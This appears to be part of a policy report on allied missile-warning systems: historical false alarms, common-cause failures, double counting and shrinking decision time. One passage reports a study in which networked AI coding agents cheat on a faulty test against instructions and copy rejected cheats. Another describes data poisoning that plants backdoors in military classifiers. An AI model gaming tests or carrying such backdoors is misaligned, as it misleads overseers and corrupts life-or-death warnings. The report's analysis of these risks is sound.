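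Engineers can shorten the wait by running old sensor recordings through new software. This should catch faults that have occurred before, but it is less helpful for anything the sensor has never detected.

### Thule, 1960

On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the moon rising over Norway and reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9% certainty, according to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015). If that figure meant the radar gave a false alarm only once in a thousand times, Bayes' rule explains why it was so misleading. In the example, which has the same false-alarm rate, one alarm left a 1% chance of attack.

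There was no second radar of the same kind to check against. Air Defense Command's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* describes a plan for three sites with overlapping coverage, in Greenland, Alaska and Britain. The Greenland site, Thule, came first, and the other two were not yet working.

NORAD's officers had to use context instead. Air Marshal Roy Slemon, the deputy commander, asked the intelligence chief, Brigadier General Harris Hull, where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and Slemon reasoned that the Soviets would not launch a massive strike on their own leader, according to Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*. Slemon was Canadian, so an ally's officer helped stop an American radar on Danish territory from misleading Washington.

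The data also looked wrong. The computer could not predict where the missiles would land, and it counted a thousand of them when American intelligence thought the Soviet Union had four operational intercontinental missiles, according to Commonplace Facts (2025). It also put them about 3,500 kilometres away, which did not match any launch site. A radar works out distance from the delay of an echo, and an echo from the moon takes more than two seconds to return. The computer may have mistaken it for the echo of a later pulse bouncing off something much closer.

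The alarm is well documented. The National Security Archive has published excerpts about it from a top-secret official study, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning* (1975), by the Institute for Defense Analyses. The details are less certain. The exchange about Khrushchev appears mainly in popular retellings, which differ on basic facts. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, for example, reports dozens of missiles, not a thousand.

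If the story is right, Khrushchev's trip had the same effect as a second sensor that detected nothing, because it made an attack much less likely before anyone looked at the radar. But context can also mislead. Two years later, when Khrushchev was in Moscow and Soviet missiles were in Cuba, the same question would have made an attack look more likely.

A false alarm occurred on 28 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban crisis. Operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, were running a test tape of a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. They got confused and reported a missile that would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m. Other radars should have been able to confirm or contradict the report but were not operating, according to Phillips's *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*. NORAD alerted its whole command and learned that the report was false when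 nothing exploded at Tampa. In November 1979, an exercise tape filled American warning screens with Soviet missiles, but this time officers checked with the radars and satellites, found that neither had detected a launch, and ended the threat assessment within six minutes.

### Przewodów, 2022

On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Allied governments knew within hours that a missile had landed, but they urgently needed to know who had fired it, because a Russian attack could have obliged NATO to defend Poland.

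Ukrainian officials initially blamed Russia for the missile blast in Poland, as did an Associated Press report that cited a senior American intelligence official, but they were wrong. Stock markets fell, eastern European governments reacted angrily, and aides woke President Joe Biden in the middle of the night in Bali, according to The Business Standard's *How the Biden White House scrambled after Poland missile blast*. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, tried to call his Russian counterpart but could not get through.

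But a NATO aircraft on patrol over Poland had tracked the missile, and a NATO military official told CNN that the alliance and Poland had received the radar tracks (Ukrainska Pravda, 2022). The same article still reported in its background section that several Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Tracks help with attribution because analysts can follow them back towards the launch point, and sensors in several places are likely to record more of a missile's path than a single sensor.

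By the next morning in Bali, Biden had told reporters that the missile's trajectory made a launch from Russia unlikely (Fortune, 2022). In private he told other leaders that it was a Ukrainian air-defence missile. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said the same day that this was the likely explanation. According to NATO's transcript, he said that the allies had a clearer picture after working on it overnight and that the missile did not have the characteristics of an attack. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, agreed that the missile was very probably Ukrainian, according to the Associated Press (2022), which had by then corrected its earlier report.

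This is good evidence that shared tracking can correct a dangerous mistake, but it has gaps. The official who talked to CNN would not say who had fired the missile. Governments may have had other evidence, such as debris. Biden's mention of the trajectory is the best public sign that tracking changed minds. The anonymous source of the false report was apparently an American intelligence official, so good data inside the alliance did not stop a false claim from coming out of it. The allies had a whole night to resolve the question, but might have only minutes in a nuclear alarm.

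Ukraine did not accept at the time that the missile was Ukrainian. Its foreign minister called the idea a Russian conspiracy theory, and Kyiv sent its own experts to look for a "Russian trace". Two sides cooperating closely against Russia thus publicly contradicted each other about who had hit a NATO country.

Later incidents show why allies cannot assume, after Przewodów, that a missile in Poland is a stray Ukrainian one. In December 2023 an object flew about 40 kilometres into Polish airspace and left within three minutes. Polish and allied radars agreed that it had left, and Poland's armed forces chief, General Wiesław Kukuła, said that everything pointed to a Russian missile, RFE/RL (2023) reported. He still sent teams to check on the ground because, he told Defence24, "the technology may fail at times". In July 2026 a missile exploded about 90 kilometres inside Poland, according to Harvey,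 Vlasova and colleagues in *Poland blames Russia for firing missile into its territory*. The missile was Russian. Polish and allied systems had been tracking a wave of Russian strikes on western Ukraine, and Polish fighters and an allied tanker aircraft took off in response, Stars and Stripes (2026) reported.

### Suez, 1956

The Suez crisis supplies a famous story about unrelated events that looked like a single attack. Much of it falls apart on inspection.

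According to Phillips, a physician who campaigned against nuclear weapons, NORAD received four reports on the night of 5 November 1956, while British and French forces were attacking Egypt. They described unidentified aircraft over Turkey, 100 Soviet MiG-15 fighters over Syria, a British Canberra bomber shot down over Syria, and the Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's plan for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. But Phillips says the aircraft over Turkey were swans, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a routine exercise.

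Phillips's 1997 account lists only four general secondary sources for all 20 of its mishaps. He introduces Goodpaster's fear with "It is reported" and does not say who reported it. Besides, NORAD did not exist until 1957.

The story has also become exaggerated. A page by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, turns Goodpaster's worry into a claim that NORAD "almost triggered nuclear strikes".

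Other sources confirm that some of the reports existed, but not Phillips's explanations of them:

- The Canberra was a reconnaissance aircraft, and Syrian fighters shot it down, according to Maloney (2026), in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back*, a history based on declassified records. Nicolle (2003), in *Canberra Down!*, puts this on the last day of the fighting. That was 6 November, so nobody could have reported it the night before.
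- The American embassy in Damascus did report more than 100 Soviet fighters, but they were MiG-17s parked in the desert, according to Flight Journal. TIME wrote that an alarm about MiGs in Syria faded in a few hours, when intelligence officers concluded that Egypt had moved its own aircraft there for safety.
- American officials did worry about the Soviet fleet. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, said on 9 November that Moscow was ready to make a show of force with ships from the Black Sea. Turkey denied that the Soviets had asked to send any through the Dardanelles.
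- Maloney's detailed account has no swans in it. It does have an unidentified jet over Cyprus.

Several alarming reports arrived over a period of days, and some had innocent explanations. The account in which all four arrived on a single night is too poorly documented to be evidence of how close the world came to nuclear war.

Even if the story were true, four such reports should not have persuaded anyone. During a regional war, fighters fly, aircraft get shot down and neighbours go on alert whether or not the Soviet Union is about to attack. Suppose each report was twice as likely before a Soviet attack as otherwise. Four independent reports would then multiply the odds of an attack by 16, raising a chance of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 6,000. By comparison, two real sensor alarms in the earlier example multiply the odds by nearly a million. In a crisis that produces hundreds of reports,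 an anxious officer can also easily find four that seem to fit an attack.

Maloney describes a less famous but better documented episode. Around 7 November the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, told Eisenhower he had information that two "unmistakably Russian planes" had attacked British air facilities. Maloney gives no sign that any such attack took place. He connects the claim with the loss of the Canberra and the jet over Cyprus, and suggests that the call may help explain why American commanders changed their military posture that day, though the record is incomplete. Britain and France had planned the invasion of Egypt in secret with Israel, and Washington opposed it, so the allies had very little common understanding of the crisis. With access to the British radar data, American officers could have asked which radar had seen the two aircraft.

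Allies that don't share sensor reports can reach very different estimates of the chance of attack. Suppose one ally's sensor raises an alarm, another's detects nothing, and neither government tells the other. With the illustrative numbers, the first government puts the chance at 1 in 100 and the second at 1 in 10 million. Both have reasoned correctly from what they know, but the first may start dispersing its aircraft while the second sees no reason to respond. If they share both reports, they should agree on 1 in 10,000.

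### Estimates of the overall risk

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate the probability of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia that starts with a false alarm. They call this inadvertent nuclear war, but in this report a response to a false alarm is accidental escalation. They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. For each type of false alarm, the model multiplies the yearly rate by the chance that it reaches national leaders and the chance that they then launch. Adding up the results gives a total rate x, and the probability of at least one such war in t years is 1 − e^(−xt).

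Their mean estimate was 2% a year and their median 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the mean fell to 1% and the median to 0.3%, with a 5,000-fold range from 0.001% to 5%.

A risk of 2% a year would imply about a 53% chance of at least one nuclear war over the 37 years that the model covers, from 1975 to 2012. No nuclear war occurred, which is a reason to favour lower figures, but not a strong one. Barrett and colleagues point out that 37 years without a nuclear war are enough to reject only estimates above about 8% a year.

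The least well-supported estimate in the model is the chance that leaders would launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of one case in which a false alarm had led a president to consider immediate retaliation. In 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian scientific rocket, and Boris Yeltsin did not launch. The model starts with every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and then updates on the historical record. With one case and no launch, this gives an average probability of one in three. That figure comes from applying the method to almost no data, so it is not a finding about how presidents behave.

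Under the same method, cutting the number of false alarms reduces the estimated risk by a smaller proportion, because fewer past alarms also mean less evidence that officers will dismiss the next one. This effect comes from the statistics, not from any study of officers. It may also occur in practice, since people who rarely see a false alarm may be more willing to believe one.

Other estimates don't settle the matter. Martin Hellman, an engineer who has written on nuclear risk, put the yearly chance of nuclear war from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis at 0.02% to 0.5%, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Barrett and colleagues also cite his rougher figure of about 1% a year from all causes. Neither figure comes from counting false alarms.

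None of these estimates is enough to determine whether an alliance should connect its sensors. The model by Barrett and colleagues covers two countries and no allies, and it treats most of its inputs as uncorrelated, an assumption that may not hold when allies share systems. Its American alarm counts stop in 1983, and NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, so outsiders cannot check whether newer sensors, more allied data or AI have made false alarms rarer.

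## How shared data and shared models spread the same error

In the example of two sensor chains, two alarms on the same day meant a 91% chance of attack only because the chains were independent. Integration can remove that independence. If two allies rely on the same relay station, database or classifier, one fault can set off both alarms, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### How much sharing it takes

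Suppose that 10% of each chain's false alarms come from a fault that both chains share, so that both alarms sound whenever it occurs. The other 90% remain independent. The chance that both chains give a false alarm on the same day is then approximately:

P(both false) ≈ βq + (1 − β)²q²

Here q = 0.001 is each chain's daily chance of a false alarm, and β = 0.1 is the share of those false alarms that come from the common fault. Reliability engineers call β the beta factor. The first term, 1 in 10,000, is the daily chance that the common fault occurs. The second, less than 1 in a million, is the chance that both chains raise false alarms independently on the same day. So nearly all the joint false alarms come from the common fault, even though it causes only a tenth of each chain's false alarms.

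Over ten million crisis days, both chains would still detect the same 98 attacks, but they would raise about 1,000 joint false alarms instead of 10. If both chains raised an alarm, the chance of an attack would therefore be about 9%.

| Share of false alarms from a common fault (β) | Joint false alarms in ten million crisis days | Chance of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% |
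| 0.1% | 20 | 83% |
| 1% | 110 | 47% |
| 10% | 1,008 | 9% |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1% |

Connecting more allies doesn't help if the same fault can affect all of them. Three independent alarms would make an attack about 99.99% likely. If 10% of each chain's false alarms come from a fault that all three share, the probability of an attack is only about 9%.

Shared faults can also hide a real attack. If each chain misses 1% of attacks, two independent chains would both miss only 1 in 10,000. If 10% of each chain's misses come from a shared blind spot, both chains would miss about 1 in 900.

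Allies can't easily learn β from experience. In ten years of daily operation, each chain would give only about four false alarms. Even if β were 10%, there would be about a 70% chance that the common fault never occurred in that time. The allies would therefore learn very little from a decade without one about whether two alarms meant a 91% chance of attack or a 9% chance. They would have to look for what the chains have in common, and the history of American warning systems suggests that people are bad at finding it.

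### Four failures

At about 5 a.m. on 24 November 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers, lost contact with its Arctic warning radars. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but that line was dead too. Duplicate or triplicate circuits were supposed to make such a double failure impossible, according to *4-Minute Nightmare*, a Washington Star report (Fryklund, 1962). An attack therefore seemed a better explanation than several breakdowns at once, and SAC's commander ordered his alert bombers to the runways.

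The backup lines all ran through one point. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* attributes the outage to a single AT&T switch in Colorado, and says the company had assured the government that the circuits were redundant when they were not. Phillips describes an overheated motor at a relay station. Both say that a bomber circling near Thule reached the radar station by radio and learned that nothing had happened. Fryklund, writing four months after the event, does not mention the bomber. He says the lines came back after just over four minutes, but the bombers kept moving as a precaution, and half of SAC's force was ready to take off 12½ minutes after the order. If the bomber story is right, the radio call was useful because it didn't pass through Colorado.

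The false report from Moorestown in October 1962 reached NORAD just before 9 a.m. and was disproved only at 9:02, when no explosion occurred near Tampa. Two earlier checks should have caught the error. The facility that normally notified operators about satellites had other work during the Cuban crisis, so they received no notice of the one that confused them. Overlapping radars were also missing. Phillips writes that the planned overlap was not always available because commanders had rushed unfinished stations into service. The crisis thus weakened both safeguards, although they shared no equipment.

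On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without him aboard. NORAD had been testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow got into the live display, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which corrects the usual story that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander reported in a letter, since published by the Archive, that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

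The four command posts agreed because they all displayed data from the same computer system. Their agreement was therefore no better evidence of an attack than a single screen, though someone who heard that four headquarters could see the attack might have found it very convincing. Only the radars and satellites provided an independent check, and the alarm ended after six minutes because they had detected no attack.

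The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go, and on 3 June the chip started replacing some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an investigation by two US senators, puts the first false display at about 2:26 a.m. The screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but bomber crews still went to their aircraft and started the engines.

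SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles after six minutes, and the Pentagon's showed 200 after twelve, according to the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Jimmy Carter. NORAD's screen showed none of this because its data arrived by another route, and NORAD could not see what the others were receiving. The officers recognised the data as false within minutes but needed 32 minutes to end their threat assessment conference. The fault came back on 6 June, despite a software change meant to catch it, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

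One well-known story may belong to this incident. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of 250 missiles, and that a second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he heard it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive dates the story to November 1979, but Phillips puts the start of that alarm at 8:50 a.m. The hour and the jump in numbers fit 3 June 1980 better.

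Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why officers recognised the June data as false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts had different numbers. The last two were luck, because if the chip had sent every post the same plausible number, only the lack of sensor detections would have shown that the data was false. The same line-check message also went to Canadian headquarters in Ottawa, so a consistent fault could have given two governments matching evidence of an attack. A faulty AI classifier gives plausible labels, and its errors are likely to be more consistent than the chip's because allies that run it on the same data will normally get the same labels.

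### One report counted twice

Double counting can occur even when every machine works as its designers intended. Suppose that an ally's radar mistakes a satellite for a missile:

1. Ally A's software gives the object the track number A17 and sends the track to ally B and to the alliance's fusion centre.
2. Ally B's command system files the track under its own number, B204, and forwards it to the same centre. Delay and rounding have slightly changed the position.
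3. The fusion software receives two tracks from two countries, with different numbers and slightly different positions. It matches them as two sightings of one object and raises its confidence that the object is real.
4. The centre sends the fused track back to ally A, whose software may count it as further confirmation of A17.

In the running example, counting one alarm twice multiplies the odds of attack by 990 a second time, which raises the estimated chance of attack from 1% to 91% without any new evidence. On Link 16, only the unit with the best track reports an object, which prevents much of this double counting within one network. It doesn't help if a gateway forwards the track to another network under a new track number.

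On the day of the Moorestown alarm, NORAD mistook the origin of another report. That afternoon, operators at a new radar in Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two possible missiles over Georgia. According to Phillips, NORAD could not tell that the report came from Laredo and attributed it to Moorestown, so it trusted the report more than it should have. Operators at Moorestown did not contradict it. By the time the report reached NORAD's commander, nobody had reported an impact, and he gave the report little credence.

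The simplest protection is to tag each observation with its time and the sensor that made it, and to keep the tag attached through every relay. Fusion software can then discard A17's second appearance. An ally that wants to hide a secret sensor can use a meaningless code instead of the sensor's name, since the software only has to match reports from the same origin. The tag should also identify the program that classified the data, because labels from the same program are not independent, even though the radar detections behind them may be. Tags can disappear when an officer or a language model summarises several reports in a paragraph.

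When software can't tell whether two estimates share an origin, it can combine them conservatively. The standard method is covariance intersection:

P_C⁻¹ = ωP_A⁻¹ + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹

x_C = P_C[ωP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − ω)P_B⁻¹x_B]

Here x_A and x_B are the two estimates of the object's position, and x_C is the combined estimate. Each P is a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain an estimate is in each direction. In one dimension, it is the square of the typical error. The software sets the weight ω between 0 and 1 to make the combined uncertainty as small as possible. Ordinary fusion for independent estimates gives each a weight of 1, but covariance intersection makes the weights add up to 1 so that a duplicate cannot add confidence.

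Suppose a radar's typical error is 1 km. If ordinary fusion receives the same track twice, it calculates an error of about 0.7 km, and with a hundred copies, 0.1 km. Covariance intersection still gives 1 km, but it can benefit from combining sensors with different strengths. If one sensor locates an object to within 1 km east–west and 10 km north–south, and another does the reverse, the combined error is about 1.4 km in each direction.

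The same approach works for alarms. The software raises each alarm's factor of 990 to a power, with the powers adding up to 1, and multiplies the results. Two alarms then count as one, and the chance of attack stays at 1%. That is right for a duplicate but far too low for two independent alarms, which should give 91%. Conservative fusion therefore loses much of the benefit of pooling sensors, and it does not replace knowing where the reports came from. It also does not correct a shared bias. If both radars place an object 50 km too far west because they use the same faulty map, the combined estimate will have the same error.

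### The same model in every headquarters

Allies' AI systems can make the same errors even if they run different models. Two companies may train their classifiers on the same launch recordings, and if those recordings include nothing from a new type of missile, both classifiers may miss it. If allies share a supplier or platform, a bad update can also reach every headquarters at once, leaving none with the old version, whose output might have shown that the labels had changed. This makes the European dependence on American military AI, which the International Centre for Defence and Security describes, a problem for missile warning as well as for politics.

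A shared model also gives an opponent one target instead of several. In data poisoning, an attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the model makes a chosen mistake, such as ignoring missiles with a certain heat pattern, but otherwise behaves normally. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* warns that poisoned data and tampered code can create such backdoors in nuclear command systems, and that opaque models may let them spread unnoticed. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, a study done with the office of NATO's chief scientist, also lists poisoning as a way to attack military AI and adds that operators may struggle to tell interference from an ordinary system failure.

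An opponent would have more reason to hide its missiles than to create a false alarm that might provoke retaliation. But data poisoning could make false alarms more dangerous. In 1979 and 1980, officers dismissed the false alarms because the sensors had detected nothing. If the officers had suspected that an opponent had taught their software to ignore missiles, the lack of detections would have reassured them much less.

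Tests of language models suggest that buying from several suppliers would restore less independence between allies' systems than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company, or with the same basic architecture, had more errors in common.

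The more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. This is a problem for an alliance, because each member will sensibly want the best model available, and the best models have the most similar errors. Choosing models from different companies does little to ensure that they make different mistakes. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

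Confidence scores may not reveal such shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 hard science questions, and all four models tested got six of them wrong. Wrong answers shared by the two companies' models typically had high confidence scores. The sample is small, and at least one of the paper's comparisons was not statistically significant, but the finding fits the larger study.

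Models that differ more tend to share fewer failures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They compressed the text that two models wrote, first separately and then together. If the models write in similar patterns, the combined file compresses better. They then tested 38 models on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum, the most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different pairs 0.086. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers hardly separated pairs with more shared failure from pairs with less.

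So choosing different models roughly halved the correlation but didn't eliminate it. If two warning chains overlapped as much as those most different pairs, they would share about 16% of each chain's false alarms, and two alarms would mean about a 6% chance of attack. These figures are only illustrative, because the models were answering exam questions, and a classifier that reads radar signals may share more or fewer of its errors with another classifier. But the assumption that β is below 1% because two models have different makers needs evidence.

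Models can also pick up bad behaviour from one another while they work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. One experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents each. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

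Vaid's results show that agents which read one another's work do not provide independent confirmation, however many of them there are. But the experiment used programming problems rather than military tasks, and cheating on a programming problem is different from misreading a radar. All the agents in the networks ran the same model, and none of them cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Models also differed a lot. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's successful cheat.

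Bad work still influenced agents after it was rejected. When an AI reviewer checked the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing one, and the cheat they saw was nearly always labeled as rejected. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted. If military agents behave similarly, an alliance that withdraws a false report from its shared picture may have to check everything its software has since built on that report.

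### Separate systems and their price

Allies can restore much of the lost independence by building sensors and models separately, even if the second system is not very good. Suppose an ally can choose between a copy of its partner's classifier, which shares 10% of its false alarms, and a cruder one that gives five times as many false alarms but shares none. When both allies' systems raise an alarm, the chance of an attack is 9% with the copy and about 66% with the cruder classifier. The drawback of the cruder classifier is that the ally would have many more single alarms to investigate.

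In June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer to get rid of the false displays. The US Department of Defense told Carter that the backup had "completely different hardware and software". The switch left officers without some of the displays they used for detailed attack assessment.

Standardisation had already caused NORAD problems. In 1970 the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs of Staff made it use the same computers as other American commands. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, these computers were too weak, and NORAD had to put off meeting 49 warning requirements. GAO advised letting NORAD buy its own computers, provided that they could still exchange data with the other commands' machines. GAO recommended this to solve the capacity problem, but the same arrangement would suit an alliance that wanted separate classifiers behind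 a common interface.

Allies that use different systems will sometimes get different answers from the same data, and people who understand both systems will need time to work out which answer is right. GAO found a similar problem in 1985, when computers at NORAD and at other commands did not process data identically. Separate development also costs more and gives up some of the convenience that led allies to buy a common platform like Maven. But Europe's planned JEWEL satellites will be a weaker check on American warnings if their software is trained on American recordings or runs on an American model.

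Scott Sagan, whose *The Limits of Safety* warned about hidden common-mode failures, has a more basic objection, that adding redundancy can backfire. Extra parts make a system more complicated and create new ways for it to fail. People may also check less carefully when they think somebody else is checking, and take more risks when they feel protected. In an alliance, five staffs could each forward a doubtful track, believing the other four had examined it.

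The American incidents support at least the first part of his argument. The Moorestown tape, the 1979 software test and the 1980 line-check message were all meant to make the warning system more reliable, and each produced a false warning of an attack. In 1985 GAO reported that false events had continued even after NORAD added redundant systems.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had corrected the machines' errors in June 1980 and that the United States was never close to nuclear war. Sagan replied that the same faults could have been much more dangerous during a serious crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. Such a coincidence was plausible, because in March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and one appeared to be heading for the United States. If the chip had failed that day instead of in June, the sensors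 would have detected real missiles during the false warning.

Despite Sagan's argument, a separately built second system is still worth having on the arithmetic. But his argument means allies should not count a system as separate until somebody has traced its data, software and communication lines back to their sources. SAC's officers believed they had several independent lines in 1961, so for about four minutes a telephone fault looked to them like a nuclear attack.

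## How faster warning changes the time left to decide and consult

The false alarm of 1961 faded because the telephone lines came back after about four minutes. In a missile attack, four minutes can be a third of the flight. The steps between a launch and an order use up much of the rest, and the leader gets what remains:

decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − consultation − transmission

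Suppose a missile lands 12 minutes after launch, and the leader's order has to reach the crews before then. If detection takes 1.5 minutes, assessment 3, consultation 3 and sending the order 2, the leader has 2.5 minutes to decide. If AI and shared data cut assessment and consultation to one minute each, the leader has 6.5. These figures are illustrative.

The software doesn't change the missile's flight time, so the four extra minutes come out of the time the staff and allies would otherwise use. In both cases, 8.5 minutes pass between detection and the last moment an order can go out, and any evidence that the alarm is false has to arrive in that time. If the object won't rise above a second radar's horizon until nine minutes after detection, assessing the first radar's data more quickly won't bring the second radar's evidence in time. Only earlier detection or faster transmission would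 leave more time for new evidence.

### Flight times

A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its flight time depends mainly on the distance. The table gives calculated times for the most energy-efficient path, ignoring air resistance and the minutes when the engine is burning. The last two columns subtract the time taken by the illustrative steps above.

| Distance | Example | Flight (minutes) | Left to decide | Left with faster assessment and consultation |
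|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 km | Regional missile fired at a neighbour | 5.5 | None | None |
| 1,000 km | Longer-range regional missile | 8 | None | 2.5 |
| 2,000 km | Medium-range missile, or a submarine off the coast | 12 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| 3,000 km | Submarine further out | 15 | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 km | Intercontinental missile | 32 | 22.5 | 26.5 |

A missile on a flatter path can arrive several minutes sooner. Cruise missiles take much longer because they fly like aircraft, but they are harder to detect because they stay low.

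The bottom row is close to a common estimate for the United States. Higgins (2025) writes in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* that American leaders may have less than 20 minutes to decide on retaliation once sensors detect a launch.

Faster software makes the most difference in the middle rows of the table. Against an intercontinental missile, it adds four minutes to the more than twenty that leaders already have, and at 500 km it adds no usable time. Seoul and Warsaw are both within 500 km of a nuclear-armed neighbour's territory, so South Korea and Poland may have the least time for consultation even though they have the most reason to want it.

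### How the extra minutes disappear

An opponent can eliminate the four-minute gain by moving its launchers closer. If it fires from 1,000 km instead of 2,000, the flight takes 8 minutes instead of 12, and the leader again has 2.5 minutes, even with the faster software. The opponent might do this because it sees that the alliance now reacts faster.

Military planners can have the same effect even if the opponent does nothing. With the faster software, the staff can brief the leader 3.5 minutes after launch instead of 7.5. Planners may then ask for a decision by minute 6 instead of minute 10, because bombers need time to get clear of their bases and missile crews want a margin. That would leave the leader 2.5 minutes to decide, as before. Higgins similarly warns that AI could shorten decision times if states rush to automate their responses.

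Missile defence can also bring the deadline forward. An interceptor may have to be launched by minute 6 to stop a missile that would land at minute 12. If a single emergency conference handles both interception and possible retaliation, the earlier deadline is likely to apply to both decisions.

Finally, the leader may skip consultation because all the allies can see the same screen. In the example, this would save only one more minute, and the leader might never learn that another ally's sensor had detected nothing.

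### The missile-defence clock

A government must launch a missile interceptor early enough to hit the incoming missile before impact, but it can choose to wait before launching a nuclear retaliation if its nuclear forces would survive the attack.

NATO met the first kind of deadline on 4 March 2026, when it intercepted the Iranian missile heading for Türkiye. It detected and destroyed the missile in less than ten minutes, according to Turkish Minute's *NATO says it intercepted last week’s Iran-fired missile headed for Turkey*. An analyst thought the missile might have come from a base at Damghan in northern Iran, about 1,600 km from the Turkish province of Hatay. A flight of that distance would have taken about ten minutes. NATO's defences shot down a fourth missile on 30 March, according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey says NATO defences downed fourth inbound Iranian missile* (2026).

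The military response took minutes, but the allies' ambassadors did not meet in the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, until 5 March, the day after the first interception. NATO says they condemned Iran and that the secretary general, Mark Rutte, praised the personnel involved. Iran denied having fired at Türkiye at all, and the two governments never agreed on what had happened.

The allies could accept that delay because nobody was considering a nuclear response. Iran had no known nuclear weapons, but several types of Russian missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If NATO shot one down, leaders would still have to find out what it had been carrying and why Russia had fired it. Even so, they would be under less pressure, because a single intercepted missile gives them little reason to retaliate within minutes.

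Quick authority to fire is of little use if the pilot cannot identify the target, as a case from 20 November 2026 shows. During a large Russian attack on Ukraine, NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany gave the pilot of a Swedish Gripen fighter a "condition based order". It allowed the pilot to shoot down an intruder over Poland once certain conditions were met, including identification of the target, according to Fakti.bg's *Swedish Gripen pilot had permission to shoot down missile over Poland*. The Kyiv Independent's *Swedish Gripen pilot unable to shoot down suspected Russian missile over Poland* reports that the pilot held fire because the weather was too bad to identify the object by eye or with the aircraft's cameras. The object was probably a Russian Kh-101 cruise missile, but the rule that stopped the pilot from firing would also have protected an airliner.

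### Why alliances are slow

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) gives the fullest argument that AI will make it harder for allies to decide together. Allies have different interests and view risk differently, so they normally set policy by bargaining. AI speeds up military operations on both sides, but there is no reason to expect it to speed up the bargaining.

In one of his examples, a crisis is under way but no one has attacked. AI-assisted surveillance detects that a rival is about to send its missile submarines or mobile launchers out of their bases, after which they will be much harder to find. The allies disagree about what to do and have very little time to discuss it. With slower intelligence, they might have learned of the move only afterwards, when there was nothing left to decide. Better warning can therefore create a deadline in a crisis that would otherwise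 have lasted for days.

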